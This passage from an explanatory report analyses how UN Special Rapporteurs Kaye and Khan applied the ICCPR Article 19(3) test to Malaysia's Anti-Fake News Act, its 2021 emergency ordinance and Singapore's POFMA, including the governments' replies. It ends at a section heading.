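# UN Special Rapporteurs on freedom of expression and national "fake news" laws

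## The Special Rapporteur's letters and the legal test for restricting false speech

The United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression is an unpaid, independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states. The Rapporteur's job includes writing to governments about laws that may breach the right to free speech. From 2018 onwards, some of these letters concerned laws against false information, often labelled "fake news", in Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and elsewhere. The letters are not binding, and their influence depends on the legal test behind them and how accurately the Rapporteur applies it to each law.

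### The post and its holders

The UN Commission on Human Rights created the post of Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression in 1993, and its successor, the Human Rights Council, has renewed it about every three years, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications*. David Kaye, an American law professor, held the post from 2014 to 2020. Irene Khan, a Bangladeshi lawyer who had earlier led Amnesty International, succeeded him. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) extended the post for three more years in resolution 61/14, and it discussed Khan's last report on 17 June 2026.

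On 8 July 2026 the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, a Mexican lawyer, for a three-year term, according to Cuarto Poder's *Celebran designación de Maldonado en ONU*. He had been a director of Article 19, a free-speech organisation, according to Cabadas (2026) in *ONU designa a Leopoldo Maldonado como relator especial*. In the autumn he was still gathering views for a report on his priorities, due in 2027. Contributions included the Association for Progressive Communications' *APC submission to the UN Special Rapporteur*. In another, summarised by Anjum (2026) in *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*, the Global Network Initiative warned him about vaguely defined bans on online content. For now, the standards that Kaye and Khan left remain in use.

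### How a communication works

The UN calls a Special Rapporteur's formal letters to governments "communications". *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (Nolan, Leibl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes urgent appeals, about violations that are under way or imminent, from allegation letters, about violations that have already happened. Rapporteurs comment on a law, bill or policy in an "other letter", abbreviated OL. For example, OL MYS 1/2018 is the first such letter to Malaysia in 2018.

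The process begins with a submission, which anyone may send without UN accreditation and without first going to a domestic court. Staff at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) check whether it is credible and falls within the Rapporteur's subject. Only one or two staff members usually support each UN expert, some experts receive hundreds of submissions a week, and not every submission leads to a letter. When the Rapporteur writes, alone or with other experts, OHCHR sends the letter to the country's diplomatic mission in Geneva, which forwards it to the national authorities.

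A government usually has 60 days to reply, but the deadline can be as short as 48 hours when the letter concerns a bill. After the deadline, OHCHR publishes the letter and any reply in an online database. It used to hold letters back until a joint report went to the Council in March, June or September, according to the International Service for Human Rights guide *Requesting a communication*. According to IPS's *Countries Hiding Responses Sent to UN Experts* (2022), the database carried only a notice of confidentiality in place of some replies, including those from Ecuador, Guatemala, India and Nepal.

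The Rapporteur cannot compel a reply or a change in the law. Nolan and colleagues, who write for an organisation that encourages activists to use the procedure, attribute its influence to expertise, visibility and public pressure. They cite Kyrgyzstan as an example of an "other letter" having an effect. Khan wrote against a draft media law there in June 2023, and the president withdrew the draft in March 2024. They also say the withdrawal followed sustained domestic opposition, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

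According to IDSN's *Submit a complaint*, which reproduces the procedure, a communication officially implies no value judgement. That description fits a letter asking a government to explain an arrest better than it fits an "other letter" such as OL MYS 1/2018. In that letter, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression (2018), then Kaye, urged Malaysia to reject its bill altogether.

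### The test in Article 19(3)

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is a treaty that binds only the states that have joined it. Its Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. Article 19(3) sets out when a state may restrict that freedom.

The fullest official reading of the clause is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that monitors the treaty. The comment is an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but only the treaty itself is binding. Open Society Justice Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011) overstates the comment's status by calling it binding on more than 165 countries.

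Under the requirement of legality, a restriction must have a basis in law, and the Committee does not consider a vote in parliament sufficient. People must have access to the law and be able to tell from its wording what they may and may not say. The wording must also guide the officials who enforce the law and not leave them unfettered discretion.

The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim. Article 19(3) lists the only legitimate aims: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. A government may use a restriction only for the purpose for which it introduced it. The listed aims are still fairly broad. For instance, the Committee counts the right to vote among the rights of others, so a state may protect voters from speech that amounts to intimidation.

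Even a clear law with a proper aim can fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. A restriction is unnecessary if the state could achieve its aim without limiting speech. In a Canadian case, the Committee rejected a ban on commercial advertising in one language because the authorities could have protected the other language community without limiting expression. In another Canadian case, it accepted the transfer of a teacher to a non-teaching post after he had published material hostile to a religious community, because the transfer protected children of that faith in the school district. Where some restriction is necessary, the state must choose the least intrusive one that would work, and the burden on the speaker must be proportionate to the interest at stake. Debate about politicians and public institutions receives especially strong protection.

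The government bears the burden of proof. The UN Human Rights Committee requires it to demonstrate the precise nature of the threat and "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The Committee also declines to apply a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights allows national authorities in judging local conditions. A government that cites its country's history or ethnic make-up must therefore still prove the danger in the particular case.

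### False statements under the test

In 2011 the Committee did not address "false news" laws by name, and its most relevant passages concern defamation and the writing of history. It advised states to avoid penalising untrue statements about public figures made in error but without malice, and it ruled out prison as a penalty for defamation. It also said the Covenant does not permit a general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. These passages leave open what a state may do about a deliberate factual lie on a matter of public interest.

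Four free-expression experts, from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted the Joint Declaration in Vienna on 3 March 2017. The UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression annexed it to the letter to Malaysia. The declaration's central rule is that general prohibitions on spreading information "based on vague and ambiguous ideas", such as "false news", are incompatible with the test and that states should abolish them.

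The experts also said that intermediaries, such as social media platforms and search engines, should not be liable for what other people post unless they have specifically intervened in the content or refused a removal order that they were technically able to carry out. The order has to come from a court or a similarly independent body, with due process. States should consider protecting individuals who share a post that they neither wrote nor altered. The standard is stricter for officials than for the public. State actors should not make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false.

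The Declaration is not a treaty. Its central rule is directed at vague prohibitions, so a government can reply that its own definition of falsity is exact. The preamble says only that prohibitions on disinformation "may violate" human rights standards.

*Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2021) uses "disinformation" for false information that people spread intentionally to cause serious social harm, and "misinformation" for false information that they spread unknowingly. Khan wrote that freedom of expression covers information and ideas whether they are true or false, and that banning false information "is not in itself a legitimate aim". Article 19(3) contains a closed list of legitimate aims, and protecting truth is not one of them. Even a perfectly precise ban would therefore fail unless the state showed a "close and concrete connection" between the ban and one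 of the listed aims.

Whether the restriction is necessary then depends partly on how directly the speech causes the harm and how severe and immediate that harm is. Khan considered criminal penalties disproportionate "in all but the most egregious cases". The Human Rights Council has also urged governments to stop imprisoning people for media offences, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.

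The test is harder to apply to harm that builds up slowly, because it requires a direct and immediate causal link between each post and the harm. Thousands of small falsehoods about a vaccine might do damage that nobody could trace to a single post. Khan acknowledged that digital technology spreads falsehoods at a scale and speed never known before, and that disinformation had hampered responses to COVID-19. But she argued that independent journalism and good public information are strong antidotes, and that governments use vague laws against journalists and opponents. This is a good argument against vague laws, but a weaker one against a narrow law in a country where journalism and public information have already failed to counter falsehoods.

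To see how the steps apply, suppose a state makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to publish news that is "wholly or partly false". Malaysia's 2018 bill used the same phrase. A reporter writes that a flood killed 40 people, and the count later turns out to be 31.

- Legality: any article with one wrong figure is partly false. The reporter cannot tell beforehand what is safe to print, and a prosecutor could charge almost any newspaper.
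- Legitimate aim: the clause mentions no harm. If the government answers that it had public order in mind, it has to show how an overstated death toll threatened public order, and the clause applies whether it did or not.
- Necessity and proportionality: publishing the official count would have dealt with the error without restricting anybody. Prison for an honest mistake is far out of proportion.

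Suppose the state instead bans people from publishing a voting date or place they know to be false in the 30 days before a vote, and allows courts to fine those who do. Anyone can check the facts, the aim is to protect the right to vote, and the harm follows directly if people turn up on the wrong day. The government would still need to explain why a quick correction by the electoral commission would not be enough, but it would have a serious case.

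### What the test still allows

In 2021 Khan gave an example close to that second law. She wrote that electoral laws may justifiably forbid falsehoods about the integrity of an election, as long as the ban is narrow, limited in time and tailored to avoid restricting political debate. She also noted that states have long had laws on defamation, consumer protection and financial fraud, each of which deals with a specific harm from false information. Article 20(2) of the Covenant goes further by requiring states to outlaw the promotion of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, whether or not the speaker is lying. The Committee had already accepted in a South Korean case that a state may restrict opinion polls just before an election.

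Khan (2025), in *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, did not change the test. She wrote that falsehood without harm does not justify a restriction, and she judged that most "fake news" laws fail on legality, necessity and proportionality. She did not repeat the example of electoral laws in her legal chapter, but she did not withdraw it in her conclusions or recommendations to states, and she confirmed that states can lawfully restrict disinformation within Article 19(3). She was, if anything, more wary of criminal law during campaigns, because governments are likely to abuse it when politics is heated.

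In her 2025 report, she defines disinformation as false or manipulated information "that causes or is intended to cause harm". This definition no longer requires intent, and the harm no longer has to be serious or social. A working definition in a report does not change anyone's legal duties, but a government seeking support for a broad statute could quote it.

Most of the practices Khan commended in 2025 involve no ban on speech. The United Kingdom's electoral commission replies directly to false posts about voting procedures, and Australia's keeps a public register of disinformation. South Africa's commission and a civil society group run a portal where people can report online harms. Independent experts assess the complaints, and there is a route of appeal. She was more guarded about Brazil. Rules from its judiciary had helped contain anti-democratic forces, but civil society groups worried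 about overreach because the electoral court had removed posts and blocked profiles on its own initiative and in secret.

### States outside the Covenant

Of Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea, only South Korea is a party to the ICCPR, so Article 19(3) is a treaty obligation for it. In *General comment No. 34*, the UN Human Rights Committee drew on several complaints against South Korea, including the one it cited for the rule about a direct and immediate connection.

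Malaysia and Singapore have not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). The UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression can still write to them, because the post covers every country regardless of which treaties it has ratified, but the legal argument changes. In his letter to Malaysia, Special Rapporteur David Kaye acknowledged that the country had not joined the ICCPR. He began with Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects expression in general terms. He then listed three treaties that Malaysia had joined, on the rights of children, women and people with disabilities, and argued that each protects expression too. He concluded that the content of Article 19 of the ICCPR should inform Malaysia's duties under those treaties, because that article is based on the Universal Declaration. He added that the legality requirement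 in Article 19(3) of the ICCPR was in line with Article 29 of the Declaration, which allows only limits that are set by law and serve purposes such as the rights of others, morality and public order.

The argument is reasonable, but it carries less force than a treaty obligation. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 as a declaration rather than a treaty, and lawyers disagree about how much of it has since become binding custom. Article 29 also allows limits for "the general welfare in a democratic society", a looser purpose than any in Article 19(3). The three treaties do bind Malaysia, but they protect particular groups, whereas a "fake news" law applies to the whole population. In her 2021 report, Khan measured laws including Malaysia's and Singapore's against Article 19(3) without setting out Kaye's extra steps, so either government could answer that it had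 never agreed to that clause.

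## Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act and the 2021 emergency ordinance

Malaysia outlawed false news twice in three years. Parliament passed the Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, a month before a general election, and repealed it after the government lost. In March 2021, a later government brought much of it back by emergency ordinance, but only for false news about COVID-19 or the proclamation of emergency. Kaye wrote to Malaysia about the 2018 bill, and Khan wrote about the 2021 ordinance.

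### Eight days in parliament

Prime Minister Najib Razak's government tabled the bill in the lower house on 26 March 2018. It planned to complete all three readings in a sitting due to end on 5 April, according to Malaysiakini's *Anti-fake news bill prescribes RM500k fine, 10 years' jail*. The bill as first tabled set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM500,000 (about US$128,000), Malay Mail (2018) reported.

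Three days later Azalina Othman Said, the minister in charge, told the house that she would soften the bill by cutting the maximum prison term to six years and making it an offence to create fake news "maliciously" rather than "knowingly", according to Malay Mail's *Government reduces jail time for fake news to six years* (2018). Malay Mail (2018) reported that the opposition forced a count at the end of the main debate on 2 April and lost by 123 to 64, and that the house passed the amended bill that evening.

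Kaye objected on Twitter the same day, calling the definitions "extremely vague" and the penalties harsh, according to Malaysiakini's *UN special rapporteur gives anti-fake news law thumbs down*. He sent a formal letter, OL MYS 1/2018, on 3 April. He wrote that he expected a vote in the coming days, but the lower house had already voted. The Senate passed the bill the same day he sent the letter, after 17 senators had spoken, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dewan Negara passes Anti-Fake News Bill 2018* (2018). The Act took effect on 11 April, when the government published it in the official gazette, according to the organisation ARTICLE 19.

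### Kaye's four objections

Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, objected mainly to the bill's definition of "fake news". It covered any news, information, data or reports that were "wholly or partly false", in any form capable of suggesting words or ideas. He argued that people could not tell from this what they were allowed to say, so the bill failed the requirement of legality. He added that letting public officials decide what is true would give them broad discretion to prosecute critics, political campaigners and people with unpopular opinions.

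The government said an independent court process would deal with cases, according to a Reuters report quoted in Digital Watch's *Malaysia's draft law Anti-Fake News Bill 2018 passed*. This fairly corrects Kaye's wording, because a minister could not convict anyone and the prosecution had to go to the Sessions Court, a trial court. But judges had no more guidance than reporters on what "partly false" meant, and police and prosecutors still chose whom to pursue.

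Kaye also described the offender as anyone who "knowingly" spreads fake news, but the government had just dropped that wording, and the official text, *Laws of Malaysia Act 803*, has "maliciously" instead. Either word should have protected a reporter who got a death toll wrong in good faith, so the main offence was narrower than the definition alone suggests.

Kaye's second objection concerned the offences and penalties, but his letter gave the maximum prison term as six years when describing the clause and ten years when criticising it. The ten-year figure came from the bill as first tabled, and ministers had announced the reduction five days before he wrote. His objection still holds, since six years is a very long sentence for a false statement that need not have harmed anyone, but the mistake gave the government an easy way to question how carefully he had read the bill.

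The duty to remove content applied even without malice. Anyone in control of a publication had to take it down immediately once they had "reasonable grounds" to believe it contained fake news. The fine for failing to do so was up to RM100,000, plus up to RM3,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that companies hosting other people's posts would have to make difficult judgements about truth quickly, under threat of heavy fines, and would have little reason to favour free expression when in doubt. Kaye asked the government to follow the Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability, which protect platforms in much the same way as the 2017 Joint Declaration.

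People affected by a publication could also ask a court to order its removal without notifying the publisher. Kaye described this power but not the related section 8(3), which critics in Malaysia singled out, according to Malaysiakini. It barred anyone from challenging a removal order that the government had obtained on grounds of public security. A publisher might therefore get no hearing either before or after the order. This was a better answer to the government's point about independent courts than anything in Kaye's letter.

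Kaye's third objection was to the bill's reach beyond Malaysia. It applied to people of any nationality, anywhere in the world, if the false news concerned Malaysia or affected a Malaysian citizen. He said this appeared incompatible with the right to share information "regardless of frontiers". This argument is weaker than his others because the Joint Declaration does not rule out restrictions that cross borders. It applies the same test to them as to other restrictions, so a narrow law with the same reach might pass. The problem with this bill was that it applied a vague offence abroad, so a foreign journalist could commit it at home and be arrested on a later visit to Malaysia.

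Finally, Kaye objected to the drafting process, because the government had reportedly not consulted the media or civil society groups. He based the public's right to debate draft laws on the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 25*, which interprets another article of the ICCPR, a treaty Malaysia has not joined. This legal basis was weak, but the facts supported his objection. Azalina said that the changes of 29 March followed suggestions from "several parties", including members of parliament, but both houses had passed the bill eight days after it was introduced.

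Kaye proposed independent fact-checking, state support for independent public service media, and public education in media literacy as alternatives to the bill. He did not discuss how well these measures would work in Malaysia or how long they would take.

### The government's defence and the first cases

Azalina told parliament that the bill would curb only "the freedom of spreading fake news". She said false stories could damage national security and harmony between Malaysia's ethnic groups, and could slowly poison readers' minds. In the Senate she argued that the authorities had struggled to control false news quickly under existing laws, according to Free Malaysia Today. When senators asked about the coming election, she called the bill's timing coincidental, The Edge Malaysia reported.

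Azalina's aims were legitimate, but prosecutors did not have to prove a threat to them, or any other harm, to secure a conviction under the Act. Her point about speed is more serious, because a false rumour of ethnic violence can do its damage within hours. That supports a power to act quickly against dangerous rumours, but it does not support imprisoning people for up to six years for any malicious falsehood on any subject.

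The first conviction came on 30 April 2018. Salah Salem Saleh Sulaiman, a Danish citizen on holiday, had posted a two-minute video criticising the police response to the killing of Fadi al-Batsh, a member of Hamas, in Kuala Lumpur. He pleaded guilty, saying he had not known the local law, and the court sentenced him to a week in prison and a fine of RM10,000, according to CPJ's *Malaysia issues first 'fake news' conviction* (2018). Sulaiman had claimed in the video that he was with al-Batsh during the shooting, so the case may have involved a falsehood as well as criticism. Because he pleaded guilty, the case gave little indication of how a court would interpret "partly false" or "maliciously" in a contested trial.

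In the week before the vote on 9 May, police announced that they were investigating Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane. DW's *Malaysian opposition snared in 'fake news' law* (2018) reports that news of a second investigation came three days later, this time of opposition leader Rafizi Ramli over comments about the filing of a candidate's nomination papers. These were investigations, not charges, and police had reason to look into a claim as serious as sabotage. Still, Kaye had warned that officials could use the law against political campaigning, and within a month they were using it to investigate their main opponents. The news site Malaysiakini challenged the Act in the High Court under the free-speech guarantee in Malaysia's constitution.

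### Repeal in two attempts

Mahathir's coalition won the election, and the new lower house voted for repeal on 16 August 2018. The Senate, whose members had passed the Act in April, blocked the repeal on 12 September by 28 votes to 21 with three abstentions, according to Bernama's *Senate rejects Anti-fake News (abolition) Bill 2018* (2018). Malay Mail (2019) reported that the lower house voted for repeal again on 9 October 2019, by 93 votes to 53. The Senate agreed on 19 December.

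Parliament of Malaysia's *Anti-Fake News (Repeal) Act 2020* (2020) records that the king assented to the repeal on 20 January 2020 and that the government gazetted it ten days later. Accounts of the Act often misdate the repeal to October 2019, when the lower house held its second vote on it. The repeal allowed pending investigations and prosecutions to continue as if the old Act were still in force.

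Mohamed Hanipa Maidin, a deputy minister, told the Senate that the government had promised to abolish unjust laws and wanted the media to be free to check its work, according to Bernama's *Dewan Negara passes repeal of Anti-Fake News Act* (2019). Digital Policy Alert noted that the government also reasoned that existing laws, such as the Penal Code, would cover false news. That contradicted Azalina's claim that existing laws were inadequate. It also meant the new government was giving up one especially broad offence but keeping the power to prosecute falsehoods.

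### The ordinance of March 2021

By 2021 Mahathir's government had fallen and Muhyiddin Yassin was prime minister. In January the king proclaimed a COVID-19 state of emergency that suspended parliament. The Emergency (Essential Powers) (No. 2) Ordinance followed on 11 March and took effect the next day without a parliamentary vote.

The *Emergency (Essential Powers) (No. 2) Ordinance 2021* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2021) repeated the 2018 Act's definition of fake news and added that it must relate to COVID-19 or the proclamation of emergency. Unlike the Act, the ordinance also required that the publisher intend to cause public fear or alarm, or that the publication be likely to cause it. But it dropped the word "maliciously", so a person who believed a false report and passed it on could commit the offence if the report was likely to alarm people.

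| | Anti-Fake News Act 2018 | Emergency ordinance 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of fake news | "Wholly or partly false", on any subject | The same, but only on COVID-19 or the proclamation of emergency |
| Further element of the main offence | Malice | Intention to cause public fear or alarm, or likelihood of causing it |
| Maximum penalty for the main offence | Six years in prison and RM500,000 | Three years in prison and RM100,000 |
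| Who orders removal | The Sessions Court; holders also had to remove content on their own judgement | A police or other authorised officer, with 24 hours to comply, or the Sessions Court |
| Parliamentary vote | Both houses | None |

The ordinance's largest step backwards was to let a police officer order anyone to take down a publication within 24 hours. The person could apply to the High Court for a review, but the ordinance did not suspend the duty to comply in the meantime. Refusal carried a fine of up to RM100,000, plus up to RM3,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. (The daily figure is from the gazette; Human Rights Watch (2021) gave it as RM300,000.) The ordinance also kept the bar on challenging court orders that the government had obtained on grounds of public order or national security. According to ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2021), this could block almost every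 challenge, because the ordinance's preamble described the epidemic as a threat to public order.

Other clauses of the ordinance had little to do with false news about the virus. Courts could admit documents "howsoever obtained" and any statement the accused had ever made to anyone, regardless of the ordinary law of evidence. Officers conducting a search could demand passwords and encryption codes, and anyone who refused faced up to a year in prison. Financing fake news carried a sentence of up to six years, as in the 2018 Act.

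As a safeguard, every prosecution required the written consent of the Public Prosecutor, although in Malaysia the attorney general, who advises the government, holds that office. The accused had to disclose documents before trial, but only after the prosecution had handed over its own. ARTICLE 19 was therefore wrong to complain that only the accused had to disclose documents.

### Khan's letter and the government's defence

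In a letter to Malaysia dated 25 March 2021 (OL MYS 5/2021), Khan warned that the ordinance's definition of fake news was too broad and could criminalise members of the public, journalists reporting on the pandemic and human rights defenders debating political issues. She also wrote, as quoted by ARTICLE 19, that the ordinance failed to define strictly "the level of intentionality required to trigger a punishment". Her criticism holds for knowledge of falsity, because the main offence did not specify whether a person had to know the news was false. The wording on fear and alarm was clear enough, but it was flawed because the news only had to be likely to cause them, even if the person did not intend it.

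According to a Malaysiakini report reposted by Mukah Pages as *Malaysia should heed UN's call to suspend 'fake news' ordinance, says professor*, she asked the government to suspend the provisions that violated international law. She also asked it to rethink its approach, since the government was reviving parts of a law that parliament had repealed. She worried that the ordinance would stifle legitimate speech on politics and health.

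Before she wrote, the communications minister, Saifuddin Abdullah, had called the ordinance a "short-term remedy" that would speed up investigations and prosecutions without limiting the courts, and said the government did not want false news to make its vaccination programme fail (Azmi, 2021, *Malaysian Officials Defend Emergency Ordinance Outlawing Fake News*). He argued that older laws were ill equipped for the growth of social media (Sipalan, 2021, *Malaysia defends coronavirus fake news law amid outcry*). He also said the ordinance covered only two issues and did not stop anyone from criticising the government (Malaysiakini, *Saifuddin*). An official at the communications regulator added that it would protect people from fraud and defamation (Malay Mail, 2021, *MCMC*).

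Protecting a vaccination programme is a legitimate aim, and the ordinance's time limit helps the government's case on proportionality. But the official figures make it harder to show that the ordinance was necessary. By March 2021 the police and the regulator had opened 287 investigations into false news about COVID-19. Azmi reported that prosecutors had brought charges in 51 cases and won 30 convictions under the Communications and Multimedia Act. Saifuddin could reply that 113 investigations were still open, which was too slow during an epidemic, but that would justify hiring investigators or simplifying procedures rather than creating a new offence with a lower threshold.

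### Whether a narrower subject cures a vague definition

Limiting the ordinance to COVID-19 and the emergency proclamation helped in some ways. It did not cover writing on unrelated subjects, such as football or land prices, and the COVID-19 part had an obvious link to public health. The Star's *Vague definition of fake news may lead to inconsistent enforcement* (2021) quoted Lawyers for Liberty, which objected that the ordinance did not define the emergency proclamation. That seems a minor flaw, since the preamble identified the proclamation by its date. ARTICLE 19 accepted that the ordinance was narrower than the 2018 Act, but argued that "relating to" was ambiguous and that whether something is "wholly or partly false" is entirely subjective.

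A court can establish whether a hospital ran out of beds, so "entirely" goes too far. But many statements about the pandemic mixed fact with prediction or inference, and scientific advice on the virus kept changing. Even people who knew that the ordinance covered COVID-19 did not know how wrong a statement had to be to count as partly false, or whose evidence would decide it.

At a press conference to defend the ordinance, reporters asked the law minister, Takiyuddin Hassan, about the claim that Muhyiddin had sought the emergency because he had lost his majority in parliament. "It is an offense. To me, it is an offense," Takiyuddin answered. He was treating a claim about a politician's motives, on a matter of the highest public interest, as a crime. The ordinance covered only two subjects, but the emergency was one of them, so that limit did not protect the claim. Ramkarpal Singh, an opposition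 lawyer, replied that it was for the courts to decide what was fake. That was true of convictions, but a police officer could order the claim removed before any court had considered it.

ARTICLE 19 found that by June 2021 police had opened at least 21 investigations under the main offence, and prosecutors had charged at least two people over claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. One investigation concerned a Facebook post that officials said could cause "public anxiety and unease" about the government's measures against the virus. Unease about government policy is much milder than panic, and a law that treats them alike can be used against ordinary criticism. The ordinance's narrower subject put fewer people at risk, but it did not resolve Khan's objection to the definition.

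### After the emergency

Takiyuddin had said that the ordinance would end with the emergency or, if parliament did not annul it, expire six months later under the constitution. The emergency ended on 1 August 2021, so the ordinance could not have lasted beyond early February 2022.

False statements online remained a crime under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, the law used in the 30 convictions. During the pandemic, section 233 punished people who sent a false communication with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass another person. Amendments that took effect in February 2025 kept false communications within the offence and raised the maximum penalty from one year in prison and a fine of RM50,000 to two years and RM500,000. The new maximum fine matches the one in the 2018 Act. Section 233 was narrower than the ordinance because it required intent directed at another person.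 But intent to annoy was enough, and Article 19(3) does not list preventing annoyance as a ground for restricting expression.

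## Singapore's online falsehoods law and the government's replies

Singapore took longer than Malaysia to prepare its law on false information, and it defended the law in more detail. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) allows any minister to order someone to attach a correction to an online statement. Kaye criticised the bill in 2019 and raised the law again in 2020, and Khan criticised it in 2021. Singapore replied each time and identified mistakes by both, although some of their objections were stronger than its replies suggested.

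### How an order works

A minister can act when a false statement of fact is available to at least one internet user in Singapore and the minister believes that action is in the public interest. Section 4 of the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) gives six examples of the public interest. Some, such as national security and public health, match the aims in Article 19(3) of the ICCPR. Others are broader, particularly preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. The list is also open-ended, unlike the one in Article 19(3).

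The usual order is a correction direction, which requires the recipient to publish a notice, in words the minister chooses, saying that the statement is false or giving the facts as the minister sees them. The statement stays up. A stop communication direction requires the recipient to make the statement unavailable in Singapore. People can receive either direction even if they had no reason to think the statement was false. Ministers can also order platforms to show corrections or remove material.

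A recipient who disagrees must first ask the minister to change or cancel the order. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court, which can set the order aside on only three grounds:

- the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore;
- the statement is true, or is not a statement of fact;
- it is technically impossible to comply.

The order stays in force during the appeal, unless the court suspends it because compliance looks technically impossible. Deadlines can be very short. In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered two early cases. The Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, received three correction directions on 14 December 2019 and had until 4 pm the next day to comply. The Online Citizen, an independent news site, received one on 22 January 2020 and had until 8 am the next day.

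A minister can issue these orders without a court, but only a court can convict someone of the Act's separate criminal offences. Section 7 makes it an offence to communicate certain false statements of fact, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to S$50,000 (about US$39,000), according to The Online Citizen's *Rights groups call on Singapore to drop charges* (2026). Defying a correction direction is also an offence, punishable by up to 12 months in prison and a fine of up to S$20,000 for an individual, or a fine of up to S$500,000 for a company.

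### Kaye's letter and the ambassador's reply

The government introduced the bill on 1 April 2019 (Parliament of Singapore, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill*, 2019). Kaye sent his letter, OL SGP 3/2019, on 24 April, and Parliament passed the bill on 8 May (CIVICUS Monitor, *Singapore parliament passes ‘Online Falsehoods Bill’ despite civil society concerns*, 2019). Foo Kok Jwee, Singapore's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, replied on 21 June, too late for the exchange to affect the vote. His letter quotes or paraphrases Kaye's objections and attributes them to "several errors" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Singapore's reply to the Special Rapporteur*, 2019).

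The first dispute was about the role of the courts. Foo quoted Kaye as writing that ministers would have "virtually unfettered discretion" to label speech they disagreed with as false. Foo correctly replied that the courts would have the final say on whether a statement was false. Kaye had also written that nobody independent would review a minister's view of the public interest. Foo answered that courts could do this through judicial review, in which they can quash a decision that is illegal, irrational or procedurally improper. Kaye was therefore wrong to say that there would be no review, but the review is limited because judges do not decide for themselves whether the order was necessary.

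Kaye had also complained that the bill set no time limit for resolving appeals and that appealing would be costly. Foo replied that such details belong in secondary rules. He wrote that a court could hear a case as early as nine days after the recipient first challenged the order, and that standard forms and low fees would help people appeal without a lawyer. He took these assurances from the law minister's speech in parliament on 7 May, 13 days after Kaye wrote. Kaye had described the bill's text accurately on time limits, so it was unfair to call this point an error. The early cases did move quickly at first. The Singapore Democratic Party, for example, was in the High Court 13 days after asking the minister to cancel the directions it had received.

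Foo's reply was strongest on criminality. Kaye had written that the bill would let ministers "adjudicate the criminality of statements" and that their directions would "effectively reverse" the presumption of innocence. This confused the directions with the bill's criminal offences. A direction involves no finding of guilt, and receiving one is not an offence. Kaye could have made the narrower point that people who are sure their statement is true must still publish the correction while they appeal, or risk prosecution for refusing.

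Kaye also expected heavy penalties to make platforms remove lawful posts as a precaution. *Facebook, rights groups hit out at Singapore's fake news bill* (Ungku, 2019) reports that Facebook had concerns about the bill too. Foo said Kaye's argument made no sense, because the minister's direction would identify the false statement and the platform would not have to judge anything. He suggested that Kaye had recycled a criticism of Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which makes platforms assess for themselves whether a post is illegal. Foo's reply answers the fear of excessive caution well, but it does not address who issues the order. Under the standard in the 2017 Joint Declaration, a platform should be liable for refusing a removal order only if the order came from a court or a similarly independent body, and a minister is neither.

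Singapore also had a much better record of consultation than Malaysia. A parliamentary committee considered 169 written submissions, held eight days of public hearings in March 2018 and published a 279-page report that September. The committee wanted a law that could stop a falsehood from going viral within hours. Foo cited research showing that corrections seldom spread faster than falsehoods online, and he argued that attaching the correction to the original post would help it catch up. This is Singapore's best argument for compulsory corrections. The government can publish its own version on its website, but many people who saw the false post will never look there.

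### What counts as false

Section 2(2)(b) defines a statement as false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", either "on its own or in the context in which it appears". The definition is circular because it uses the word "false" to define itself. The other wording only widens it to include misleading and partly false statements. Malaysia's Act also covered partly false statements.

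Foo replied that the definition came from existing case law on crime, contracts and civil wrongs, and that the courts would use that law to separate fact from opinion. This helps a little, since judges routinely decide whether statements are false. But they usually require something besides falsity, such as dishonesty in a fraud case or damage to reputation in a defamation case. To issue a correction direction under POFMA, a minister needs only a false statement and the opinion that the direction is in the public interest.

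Academics Against Disinformation (2019), a group of scholars whose letter to the education minister had 125 signatories by 7 May, argued that researchers often dispute what people accept as fact, so a finding that looks false today may turn out to be right. The education ministry assured them that the law would not affect academic work, but they wanted that assurance written into the bill.

Kaye had warned that a minister could take part of an accurate statement out of context and call it false. Foo wrote that it would be "absurd" for the bill to permit this. Two years later, the Court of Appeal came close to Kaye's reading. It refused to strike out the words "wholly or in part", and gave the example of a headline that is not false when read carefully with the whole article but misleads people who read only the headline. A minister may be able to act against that headline. It is enough that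 an appreciable segment of readers, or a particular class of them, would take the false meaning, even if others would reasonably take a true one. What the writer meant is irrelevant. This is sensible in that many people read only headlines, but it means writers have to guess how the least careful readers will understand them, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that people must be able to tell in advance what they may say.

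### The pandemic report and Article 19(3)

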